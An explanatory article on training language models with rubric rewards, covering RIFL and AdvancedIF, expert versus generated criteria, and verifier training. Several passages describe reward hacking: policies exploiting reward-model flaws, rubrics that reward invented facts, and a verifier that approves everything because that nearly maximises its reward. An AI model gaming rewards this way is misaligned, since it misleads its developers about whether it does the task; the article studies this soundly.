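# Training language models with human-written rubrics as reward signals

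## What is a rubric reward, and why is one needed?

In language model training, a rubric is a list of yes/no criteria that a good response to a particular prompt must meet. The term comes from educational measurement, where a marking scheme turns a teacher's sense of good work into points that a colleague could apply in the same way. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: the criteria are in plain words, their relation to one another is explicit, each is independent of the rest, and a second evaluator could check each one and reach the same verdict.

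Developers first used such lists mainly to grade finished models, but more recently they have also used them for training. A second language model, the verifier, checks a response against each criterion, and its verdicts become the reward in reinforcement learning. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Meta, describes one such system, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), which the group applied to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. The paper also presents a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with expert-written rubrics.

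### How a reward trains a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes a response by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, and reinforcement learning makes use of that variation. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and produces a response. Something outside the policy then gives the response a single number, the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less so. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, treats one prompt, one response and one reward as a complete episode.

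The policy receives no correct answers during this stage. It learns what people want only through the reward, so it also learns any flaws in the reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the usual failure, in which the policy exploits the reward model's imperfections and may end up producing nonsensical text that scores well.

The standard restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Developers keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model, and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the copy is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training began. The penalty can also stop a policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response, which is why DeepMind's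 Glaese, McAleese and colleagues applied it to their dialogue agent, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) notes that it also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

RIFL puts the reward and the penalty into one objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

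$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|q)}\big[R(q,o,r)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|q)\big]\Big]$$

Here q is a prompt, r = {r₁, …, r_d} is its rubric of d criteria, and 𝒟 is the training set of prompt–rubric pairs. The policy π_θ, with parameters θ, produces the response o, which receives the reward R(q, o, r). The outer 𝔼 is an average over prompts, and the inner 𝔼 is an average over the policy's responses to each prompt. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log π_θ(o|q) − log π_ref(o|q) over the policy's responses, and it equals zero when the two models give every response the same probability.

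The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.1 and that a response has become ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The difference in natural logarithms is then about 2.3, so the penalty on that response is 0.23. The reward in RIFL is at most 1, and a rise from 0 to 1 would outweigh this penalty, but a gain of less than 0.23 would not.

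Except for the r inside R, this is essentially the objective that Ouyang and colleagues wrote down in 2022, which also had an optional term for ordinary pretraining text. A rubric changes where the number R comes from.

### Where the reward can come from

Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from human comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded all its pairs, from 6 up to 36. On these pairs the group trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number. The loss for a single pair is

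$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the response that the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above its rival. The method works wherever people can tell which of two responses they like better, which covers nearly everything users ask for.

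A reward model's score is hard to interpret. Suppose a user gives eight instructions. Response A breaks one of them, response B breaks a different one and is also longer, and the labeller picks A. The label doesn't record which instruction decided the choice, or whether length did. The reward model has to infer the reasons from many such choices, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that models of this kind tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and annotator biases. Publishing the labels doesn't help much. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can feasibly summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels. A developer who wants a model to follow every instruction can't tell from a score of 1.4 which instruction the response broke, or whether it broke any.

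A program gives a much cleaner signal than a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the objective but replaced the reward model with a deterministic check, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check may compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run unit tests on code. In the overview *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits this approach with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because fixed rules are harder to exploit than a learned model and so permit longer training runs. Because it relies on fixed rules, the approach only works for tasks whose outcomes can be checked automatically.

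A script can check some instructions, such as a word count or a ban on a certain letter. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, consists of instructions that a program can verify. Other requests are harder to check. He and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an invitation to a four-year-old's dragon-themed birthday party. The user wants only five exclamation points, which a script can count, but also the voice of a friendly dragon, two reasons why the child loves dragons, and a closing riddle whose answer is how to RSVP. No simple script can check whether the riddle works. A script that checked only the countable instructions would give full reward to an invitation that ignored the others, even though the request is to follow all of them. Checking is harder still in longer conversations, because an instruction from the first turn may still apply in the last, and the multi-turn dialogues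 in AdvancedIF average almost eight turns.

A rubric keeps the pass/fail format of a program-checked reward, but a language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics a middle ground and note that a program-checked reward is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion checked by a script. Splitting the request into criteria also makes judging easier. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI observed that language models classify more accurately when asked a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when asked to rate a response against a long policy.

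The verifier for a rubric reward is itself a model and makes errors, so rubric rewards lack the certainty that made program-checked rewards attractive. These errors can be frequent. In tests by Mu and colleagues, average accuracy on narrow yes/no questions was 44% with the smallest grader and 94% with the largest. In return, rubric rewards cover a wider range of tasks, and a person can interpret them because they show which criterion a failed response did not meet.

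### A rubric for hikes in the Ozarks

The AdvancedIF paper includes a complete small example. The user wants hiking suggestions in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States, and has already received one set in an earlier turn. An expert wrote seven criteria for the new response, and the paper prints the expert annotation of one response against them. In condensed form:

| | Criterion | Finding | Verdict |
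|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | Eight hikes | 1 |
| 2 | Trail name as a header in bold, italics and underline | Bold only | 0 |
| 3 | One to three brief paragraphs describing each hike | Two per hike | 1 |
| 4 | Hikes in order of average time, shortest first | Order correct | 1 |
| 5 | Length of time at the end of each section | Every hike has a time | 1 |
| 6 | Times in hours and minutes, in a set format | All match | 1 |
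| 7 | Two named trails from the previous turn replaced by others | Both replaced | 1 |

The verdicts form the vector **v** = (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). During training, the verifier has to produce such a vector by itself for every response the policy samples. It receives the conversation, the response and the rubric in one prompt, and returns an answer to each question plus an overall yes or no. He and colleagues trained it on annotated examples like this one. A rule then reduces the vector to one number. RIFL's default rule gives a reward of 1 only if every verdict is 1, so this response gets 0. A reward equal to the share of criteria met would be 6/7, or about 0.86.

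The failure here is minor, and a labeller comparing two whole responses could easily overlook it. A script could have caught it by checking the number of hikes or the format of the times. But that script would be useless for the next prompt, which is much of the difficulty with scripts. Other criteria on the list need a reader to recognise that a paragraph describes the hike, or that a trail is different from the one the user rejected.

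No criterion in the rubric directly tests whether the stated times are accurate, so a walker who relies on a response with seven 1s could still end up on a much longer hike than expected. He et al. deliberately avoided prompts that overlap with factual accuracy so they could concentrate on instruction following. The reward gives the policy no incentive to get anything right beyond the listed criteria.

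### From fixed principles to trained verifiers

The first written criteria in this line of work were the same for every conversation. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten general principles. A model compared pairs of responses using one of the principles, and its choices trained a preference model. Anyone could read the principles, but the policy still received a single unexplained number. Sparrow, an agent built by Glaese and colleagues three months earlier, was closer to today's rubric rewards. They wrote 23 rules, including a ban on financial advice, and asked participants to lure the agent into breaking a particular rule and then record whether it had. A "rule reward model" learned to predict these yes/no judgements, and the reward combined its average score across the rules with a preference score. When participants probed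 the finished agent in this way, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations. Sparrow is an exception to Chen and colleagues' description of rubrics up to 2023 as primarily instruments of evaluation. In 2024, Mu and colleagues used short propositions about refusals, such as that the response contains an apology or is judgmental. A language model estimated the probability that each was true, and a weighted sum of the estimates was added directly to the usual reward. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand, but used the labels to adjust the model's prompts rather than to train it.

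Some criteria, such as a demand for five to eight hikes, apply to only one conversation, unlike a general rule against threats. In July 2025 two papers switched to criteria specific to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and used an off-the-shelf model to check responses against them. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse, which they attributed to the list missing what individual prompts required. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, extracted a checklist from each instruction. They wanted every item to be objective and narrow because, they argued, crediting a bad response often harms reinforcement learning more than failing a good one. RIFL, introduced that November in the preprint of *AdvancedIF* (2025), combined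 prompt-specific criteria with Sparrow's idea of a verifier trained on human verdicts, and added the annotators' written justifications to the training data. RIFL's verifier has a harder task than Sparrow's rule reward model, which had 23 rules to learn, because it must apply a new list of criteria for every prompt.

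## Who writes the criteria, and does human authorship matter?

People wrote every prompt and criterion in AdvancedIF. In a footnote to the preprint, He and colleagues name their vendor as Surge AI, a company that sells human-written training and evaluation data. The same annotator wrote each prompt and its rubric of up to 20 criteria, so that the criteria would reflect what the prompt's author wanted. Other people then reviewed the rubric over several rounds. For multi-turn dialogues, the annotator talked with a language model before writing the final instructions. The rubric covers only the response to those instructions, so it can miss a mistake the model made earlier in the conversation.

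The group kept a prompt only if the model broke an instruction in its final response. This makes the benchmark hard, so a model's score on it is probably lower than its success rate in everyday use. He et al. acknowledge that prompts collected this way may not represent the full range of real applications.

### What the benchmark contains

The dialogues fall into three categories. Complex prompts are single requests with six or more instructions on things like tone, length and format. Carried context covers conversations in which earlier instructions still apply. In an example from Surge AI (2025), a user planning a weekend in Florida wants to be back at the hotel by 8 p.m. The hotel is 40 minutes from downtown, so a correct plan must have the user leave downtown by 7:20. The system prompt category tests standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message.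 One system prompt sets up a fitness coach called Jack, who may use at most two emojis and no exclamation points. The user in that dialogue has a torn knee ligament and wants to look "ripped" for a wedding in two months.

The table shows each category's size and the ACL paper's scores for models with extended reasoning switched on. A response counted as a success only if the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marked every criterion as met. The average weights the categories equally.

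| | Complex | Carried context | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 402 | 736 | 507 | |
| Mean criteria per rubric | 7.44 | 6.08 | 9.81 | |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |

Rubric length accounts for part of the difference between categories, because a longer rubric gives a response more chances to fail. If GPT-5 met each criterion independently and every rubric had the mean length for its category, its scores would correspond to meeting about 98% of the criteria in complex prompts, 97% in system prompts and 95% in carried context. By this rough estimate, carried context is the hardest category for GPT-5, although it scores slightly higher there than in system prompts.

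Newer models have passed these scores. *The AdvancedIF leaderboard* from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce AI training data, has a top score of 86.7%. LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF Leaderboard* lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 at 85.0%. Both are only loosely comparable with the table, because results depend on the judge and the test settings. Even the original group reported different scores for Gemini 3 Pro with minimal reasoning, 74.5% in the preprint and 69.4% in the ACL version.

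### The criteria behind RIFL's reward

Meta used the human-written rubrics as reward signals for reinforcement learning, as Surge AI describes, but only indirectly. People wrote the policy's training prompts, but a model, the rubric generator, wrote the accompanying rubrics. To build the generator, He and colleagues collected roughly 20,000 to 30,000 expert rubrics for a separate set of prompts and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 4 Maverick on them for one pass through the data. They then ran the generator on about 10,000 prompts to make the policy's training set. They wrote only two criteria for that set by hand, both generic, and attached them to every prompt to discourage reward hacking.

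The group says it used a generator because human labelling is impractical for large-scale training data. This is a little hard to reconcile with the fact that it had already collected two to three times as many expert rubrics as it went on to generate. But the generator may prove useful later, because it can write rubrics for any number of new prompts at little cost.

To test the generator, the group set aside some prompts with expert rubrics and had a language model match the generated criteria to the experts' criteria by meaning. Precision, P, is the share of generated criteria that an expert also wrote. Recall, R, is the share of the expert's criteria that the generator found. The F1 score combines them:

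$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the generator produced eight criteria for the Ozarks hikes and six of them matched the rubric's seven, precision would be 6/8, recall 6/7 and F1 0.80. The fine-tuned generator scored 0.790, compared with 0.639 for Maverick before tuning. An F1 at this level therefore corresponds to roughly one missing criterion and two extra ones in a rubric of this size.

Missing and extra criteria distort the reward in opposite directions. If the generator omits the criterion about header formatting, the Ozarks response with plain bold headers gets a reward of 1 instead of 0. Since no response is penalized for ignoring that instruction, the policy has no reason to follow it. If the generator instead adds a criterion requiring a difficulty rating for each trail, which the user never requested, a response that does everything the user wanted gets 0 unless it also rates the trails.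 The policy either learns to add ratings or, if none of its sampled responses includes them, receives 0 every time and learns nothing from the prompt. Some extra criteria, such as a requirement that the response be in English, do no damage because they would almost never change the reward.

Under a fractional reward, both errors have smaller effects. The missing criterion raises the original response's score from 6/7 to 6/6, and the invented one lowers a perfect response's score from 7/7 to 7/8.

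He and colleagues report only the F1 score, which doesn't show the balance between missed and extra criteria. An F1 of 0.790 is compatible with any recall from about 0.65 upwards. F1 also gives a trivial criterion the same weight as a vital one, and counts an extra criterion as an error even if the expert forgot it. The group trained the verifier on verdicts about expert rubrics but then used it to apply generated ones. Its published agreement with people was measured on the expert-labelled golden set, so it may not hold for criteria that the generator wrote.

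### Training on experts' criteria

Other experiments use human-written criteria without training a generator. Surge AI trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ComplexConstraints, a set of 1,000 prompts, with a tenth held back for testing. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt, and the reward was the share of them that the verifier judged met. Most of the prompts involve professional writing or planning. For instance, one constraint is not to assign anyone with a religious dietary restriction to pork preparation, so the model has to work out which employees that excludes. The trained model improved on outside benchmarks, including AdvancedIF. Surge did not train a second copy on generated criteria for the same prompts, so the experiment shows that expert criteria can work as a reward, but not that they work better than generated ones.

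Gunjal and colleagues did make that comparison, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. They held out 1,000 prompts for testing and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 of the rest, changing only the source of the reward. In the rubric conditions, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, used the whole rubric to give a single rating from 1 to 10. For some of the generated rubrics, the generator was also given a reference answer to the medical question.

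| Source of the reward | Score on held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Generated rubric, without reference answer | 32.0% |
| No rubric, rating against reference answer | 31.7% |
| No rubric, rating of the response alone | 23.9% |

Training on physicians' rubrics scored 2.8 percentage points higher than training on rubrics generated from the prompt alone. The advantage disappeared when the generator also had a reference answer. This is surprising because the test used physicians' rubrics, which should have favoured a policy trained on the same kind of criteria.

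The differences are small enough for chance to matter. In a related test without reference answers, a policy trained with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.9%, while one trained with rubrics from the 32-billion-parameter version scored 31.1%. A larger model should not write worse rubrics, so gaps of about a point probably mean little. In the same test, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, close to the physicians' result.

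Gunjal and colleagues conclude that purely synthetic rubrics still fall short in high-stakes fields and that expert guidance is important. Their results fit that conclusion if guidance can include more than experts writing the criteria themselves. A model can also use a reference answer to identify which facts and recommendations matter, then write the criteria itself. Preferences can serve a similar purpose. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model writes criteria by contrasting a chosen response with a rejected one, and the researchers keep only rubrics that are consistent with the preference label.

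Models seem weaker at anticipating mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues' generated rubrics include "pitfall" criteria, which warn against common errors. Removing these criteria left the trained policy's score unchanged at 37.2%, while cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The group suspects that writing good pitfall criteria takes a sense of how responses are likely to go wrong, which often requires human expertise.

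### A gap of 27 points in judging

Much stronger evidence for human authorship comes from a test that involved no policy training. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,147 pairs of responses from existing benchmarks, each with a human label for the better response. Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, dropping anything subjective or inessential.

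The researchers then asked language models to choose the better of two responses with no rubric, with a rubric the model had generated itself, and with the experts' rubric. GPT-5.1 chose correctly in 51.5% of pairs without a rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the experts'. Across seven judges, replacing generated rubrics with expert ones raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. Surge AI cites the roughly 27-point figure as support for expert-written training data.

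The main problem seems to be the generated criteria, not how judges use them. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with expert rubrics but only 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. Sampling more generated rubrics did not help either; GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the experts' list, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it generated itself.

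In one prompt, the user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria require the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that makes up a rate of 3% passes and one that asks the user fails. Used as a reward, this rubric would teach a policy to invent missing information. This is worse than an extra formatting demand because the wrong response scores higher.

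There are good reasons not to expect a 27-point gap in RIFL. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Their generators also worked from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning on expert rubrics, and only the expert rubrics had been reviewed.

The gap also varies greatly by subject. With one rubric-writing method, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 25.3% to 91.3% on safety prompts when it received expert rubrics, because its own rubrics tended to reward compliance where the experts wanted a refusal. On instruction-following prompts, the closest to RIFL's task, it improved only from 74.2% to 85.5%, and DeepSeek-v3.2 improved from 62.9% to 71.0%. That category has only about a hundred pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible because a user who lists the requirements has already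 written much of the rubric.

*RubricBench* reports much lower F1 scores than RIFL's 0.790. Zhang and colleagues also matched generated criteria to experts' criteria, and the best of five methods reached an F1 of only 0.383. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the expert rubric. But they counted a match only if two criteria would accept and reject essentially the same responses, and their prompts often left requirements unstated. Even untuned Maverick scored 0.639 in the RIFL test, well above their best result, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the prompts and the matching rule. The rise from 0.639 to 0.790 is good evidence that fine-tuning helped, but the 0.790 is hard to interpret on its own.

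It is still unclear why a large gap in judging shrinks to two or three points in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment. The difficulty of the pairs probably explains part of this. Training also averages over thousands of prompts, so an odd criterion in one rubric may have little effect if other rubrics don't repeat it. A consistent bias, such as rewarding invented assumptions, would not average out. HealthBench scores for one 7-billion-parameter policy can't show how often such biases occur elsewhere.

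### Checking a criterion against the verifier

Surge AI tests each criterion before using it as a reward, because even an expert's criterion is little use if the verifier applies it wrongly. After drafting a criterion, the writer grades a reference response by hand and checks that the verifier gives the same grade. If it doesn't, the writer looks for an ambiguity in the wording and revises it. The writer then edits the response so that the correct grade flips, and checks that the verifier's grade flips too.

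Editing the response tests whether the verifier applies the criterion of five to eight hikes. The Ozarks response has eight, so the correct verdict is yes. A verifier that ignored the number and approved any tidy list of hikes would also return yes, and the criterion's author would see nothing wrong. Adding a ninth hike makes the correct verdict no. If the verifier still returns yes, its first verdict was correct only by chance.

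This test doesn't show whether the criterion requires the right thing. In Surge's example, a user wants the last three characters of each filename to extract the file extensions. For photo.jpeg, the last three characters are "peg". A criterion that requires exactly three characters would be easy to verify but would reward a useless answer. Surge tells its writers to base criteria on the user's purpose, which here means taking everything after the final dot.

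The writers also test their prompts on frontier models and adjust the difficulty so that the models sometimes succeed. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from it.

These are sensible precautions, but Surge gives no figures for how many criteria fail the flipping test or how much the test improves a trained policy. Surge also has a commercial interest in the case for expert-written data, since it supplied the data for AdvancedIF. The test covers particular edits to a reference response, while a policy in training will produce many responses that the criterion's author never imagined. The test also doesn't depend on who drafted the criterion, so a developer could apply it to a sample of generated rubrics, with a person supplying only the correct verdicts. This would cost much less than writing every rubric by hand.

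## How is a verifier trained from annotators' justifications?

RIFL trains the verifier, whereas Surge AI's test keeps the verifier fixed and rewords the criterion until the verifier applies it correctly. For RIFL, He and colleagues found that prompting an existing model to check the criteria did not give the best results, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 4 Maverick on expert annotations.

Each annotator received a user's prompt, a model's response and the rubric, then decided whether the response met each criterion and wrote a justification for every decision. For the header criterion in the Ozarks rubric, the entry reads: "Headers are bolded but not italicized/underlined; format incorrect. Hence, No." The group calls these annotated evaluations its golden set. It first trained the verifier to imitate them, then used reinforcement learning to train it to match the expert annotators' verdicts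 while generating its own justifications.

### Imitating the annotators

The imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts. The input x contains the conversation, the response and the rubric, and the target y is the annotator's complete evaluation. The standard loss for this kind of training is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\phi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the evaluation, y_{<t} is everything before it, and φ stands for the verifier's parameters. The loss falls as the verifier assigns more probability to the words that the annotator wrote.

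The verdict is only one of the ten words in the header entry. Since the standard loss counts every token equally, most of the training goes into reproducing justifications. This can still improve the verdicts, because a language model generates each word based on the ones before it. Once the verifier has written that the headers lack italics, "No" is the natural conclusion. In the entry for the first criterion, the annotator notes that the response includes eight hikes, then concludes "Yes". A verifier that had to give its verdict first would need to count the hikes without writing anything down.

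Imitation also prepares the verifier for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. If the untrained model approved the Ozarks headers in every attempt, all attempts would earn the same reward on that criterion, and the model would never learn to reject them. Training on entries that end in "No" makes it more likely that some attempts will reject the headers.

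### Rewarding the right verdict

The reinforcement learning stage uses about 14,000 prompts. The verifier now writes its own justification and verdict for each criterion, and a program compares the verdicts with the expert's. For a rubric of d criteria, the reward is the share that match:

$$R_{\text{verifier}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat v_i=v_i\right]$$

Here v_i is the expert's verdict on criterion i, v̂_i is the verifier's, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't.

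This reward doesn't require another model as a judge, because the verifier is trained on old responses that experts have already labelled. When the policy writes a new list of hikes, there are no labels for it, so something has to judge whether the list meets the criteria. The verifier can evaluate the same old response many times, in different words, and a program can compare every attempt with the same seven labels. He and colleagues therefore describe this stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the name that *Tulu 3* gave to training with program-checked rewards. The labels are still human opinions, though, so if the annotator miscounted the hikes, the verifier is rewarded for agreeing with the mistake.

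The reward doesn't depend on the justification, so a verifier that wrongly claims the Ozarks headers aren't bold, and concludes "No", gets full credit for that criterion. The expert's explanation isn't used at this stage either, so labels alone would have been enough for these 14,000 prompts. If their rubrics were about as long as those in AdvancedIF, which average 7.6 criteria, a developer who repeated the procedure could save annotators from writing more than 100,000 justifications. But this might make the labels less accurate, because an annotator who has to write down a count is probably more likely to count. He and colleagues do not measure whether justifications improved the labels.

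### The reward for approving everything

The expert's verdicts on the Ozarks response were (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). A verifier that always answers "Yes", regardless of the response, matches six of the seven and scores 0.86. The table compares it with a perfect verifier and with one that catches the header failure but wrongly answers "No" on the order of the hikes. The last column gives the policy's reward for this response under RIFL's default rule, which requires every verdict to be "Yes".

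| Verifier's behaviour | Matching verdicts | Verifier's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict correct | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Yes" to everything | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Catches the headers, wrongly fails the order | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0 |

The two flawed verifiers receive the same reward in training but would have opposite effects on the policy. The verifier that approves everything rewards a response that broke an instruction. The other verifier's mistaken objection does no harm here because the response deserved 0 anyway, but the same mistake on a flawless response would wrongly withhold the reward.

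This follows from the reward, which treats a wrong "Yes" and a wrong "No" equally. Suppose that, given the evidence, a response has a 60% chance of meeting a criterion. Answering "Yes" then earns an average of 0.6 and "No" earns 0.4, so the verifier does best by answering "Yes", even though 40% of such responses fail. When most responses meet most criteria, the verifier tends to approve doubtful cases. It learns to report a failure only when the evidence makes failure more likely than not.

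Some training algorithms compensate for the narrow gap between 0.86 and 1. He and colleagues do not name the one they used for the verifier, but a common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose that one of eight attempts catches the header failure and the others approve everything. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.047, so the successful attempt scores (1 − 0.875)/0.047, or about 2.6, and the others about −0.4. The division makes the gap's original size irrelevant. At least one attempt must still catch the failure, which is why the earlier examples of "No" are valuable.

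A model can often agree with human graders without being able to tell which answers meet a criterion. In *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash mark students' chemistry exam answers against criteria that human graders had already applied. On one criterion, the model agreed with the graders on 93.1% of 29 answers. Its agreement beyond chance was zero, because it could have reached the same figure by passing every student.

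Developers could discourage this by rewarding the average of the verifier's match rates on the expert's "Yes" and "No" labels. Approving everything on the Ozarks response would then earn 0.5 instead of 0.86. They could also collect more responses that fail. He and colleagues report neither experiment, but their verifier did not end up approving everything. Its agreement with experts, measured by an F1 score over whole rubrics, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning.

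### Do the written reasons help?

The paper gives no result for a verifier trained on labels alone, so it can't show how much of this improvement came from the justifications. The imitation stage taught the output format, the experts' verdicts and their reasons together. To separate their effects, the researchers would have to repeat that stage on the same 5,000 prompts with verdicts alone, and again with reasons written by a model, then apply the same reinforcement learning to each version. Other research offers evidence on parts of the question, mostly from judges that choose the better of two responses.

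There is fairly good evidence that judges benefit from reasoning before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that wrote out their reasoning averaged 84.45 on a multilingual test of judging, while versions that didn't averaged 75.57. Better prompts helped the non-reasoning judges but didn't close the gap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent on both easy and hard comparisons when they stopped writing an explanation before their verdict. Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy, since a judge can consistently make the same mistake.

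The benefit of reasoning seems to shrink as models grow. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tests judges that apply separate criteria to responses about images, which is closer to a verifier's task than judging overall preference. One of its model families can switch reasoning on or off without changing its parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning unusually well. Smaller models gained more from reasoning than larger ones, which gained little, and the researchers warn that extra reasoning may amplify a large judge's biases. Rao and Callison-Burch also consider the evidence mixed and leave reasoning as a setting users can adjust. Maverick is a large model, so RIFL's verifier may benefit less from its written reasons than a small verifier would.

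A judge can also learn to reason without any human examples. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with GRPO to pick the better of two responses, rewarding only the final choice. They built their 22,000 training pairs automatically. For each of 17,000 everyday requests, a model distorted the instruction and answered the distorted version, which gave a response known to be worse. The other 5,000 pairs each matched a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

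The most relevant of their tests is FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 response pairs in which the judge must check whether the responses satisfy constraints such as a word limit. The judge gets credit only if it picks the right response whichever one is shown first, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before judge training | 30.2% | 52.2% |
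| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 40.9% | 54.6% |
| EvalPlanner | 45.3% | 65.4% |
| J1 | 48.3% | 69.3% |

EvalPlanner used the same pairs as J1 but learned from a fixed set of better and worse reasoning samples, refreshed once, while J1 kept generating new samples during training. At the larger model size, their scores differ by about four points, or eight pairs, which could be chance, but J1's 17-point lead over the untrained model is too large for that. J1's gain was smaller on a separate set of pairs from IFEval, where a program had checked which response followed the instructions. It raised the larger model's score from 62.3% to 67.3% and the smaller model's only from 52.8% to 54.0%, when random guessing would score 50%.

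During training, J1's judges came to use about 500 tokens of reasoning per comparison. They learned to list evaluation criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck their conclusions, although the reward required none of this. This suggests that RIFL's reinforcement learning stage could improve a verifier even without annotators' justifications. J1 doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributed, because all of its training recipes have the judge reason before it answers.

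A model can also write the examples for the imitation stage. *Think-J* (2025) prepared a judge with just 707 examples, using reasons from DeepSeek-R1. R1 tends to deliberate at length and then summarise. The researchers suspected that judging rarely needs detailed step-by-step reasoning, so they kept only the summaries. These would have looked much like annotators' justifications and cost far less.

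*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides the best argument for collecting the experts' reasons. The researchers used one model as the gold standard and trained other judges to stand in for it when rewarding a policy. The gold standard rated policies trained with judges that reasoned much higher than those trained with judges that didn't. But this advantage depended on training the reasoning judges on the gold standard's reasoning and letting them reason at length. In RIFL the experts are the gold standard, so their justifications might serve the same purpose. The analogy is loose, because a ten-word note records much less of an expert's thinking than a long trace records of a model's.

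These experiments are good evidence that a verifier should write a reason before its verdict, particularly if it is a small model. It is plausible that people should write the training reasons, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

### Grading the reasons as well

Several research groups worry that a judge rewarded only for its verdicts will reach them for the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore uses human explanations during reinforcement learning, whereas RIFL discards them at that stage. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict. The judge therefore earns nothing if its verdict is wrong or if none of its reasons match the human explanation.

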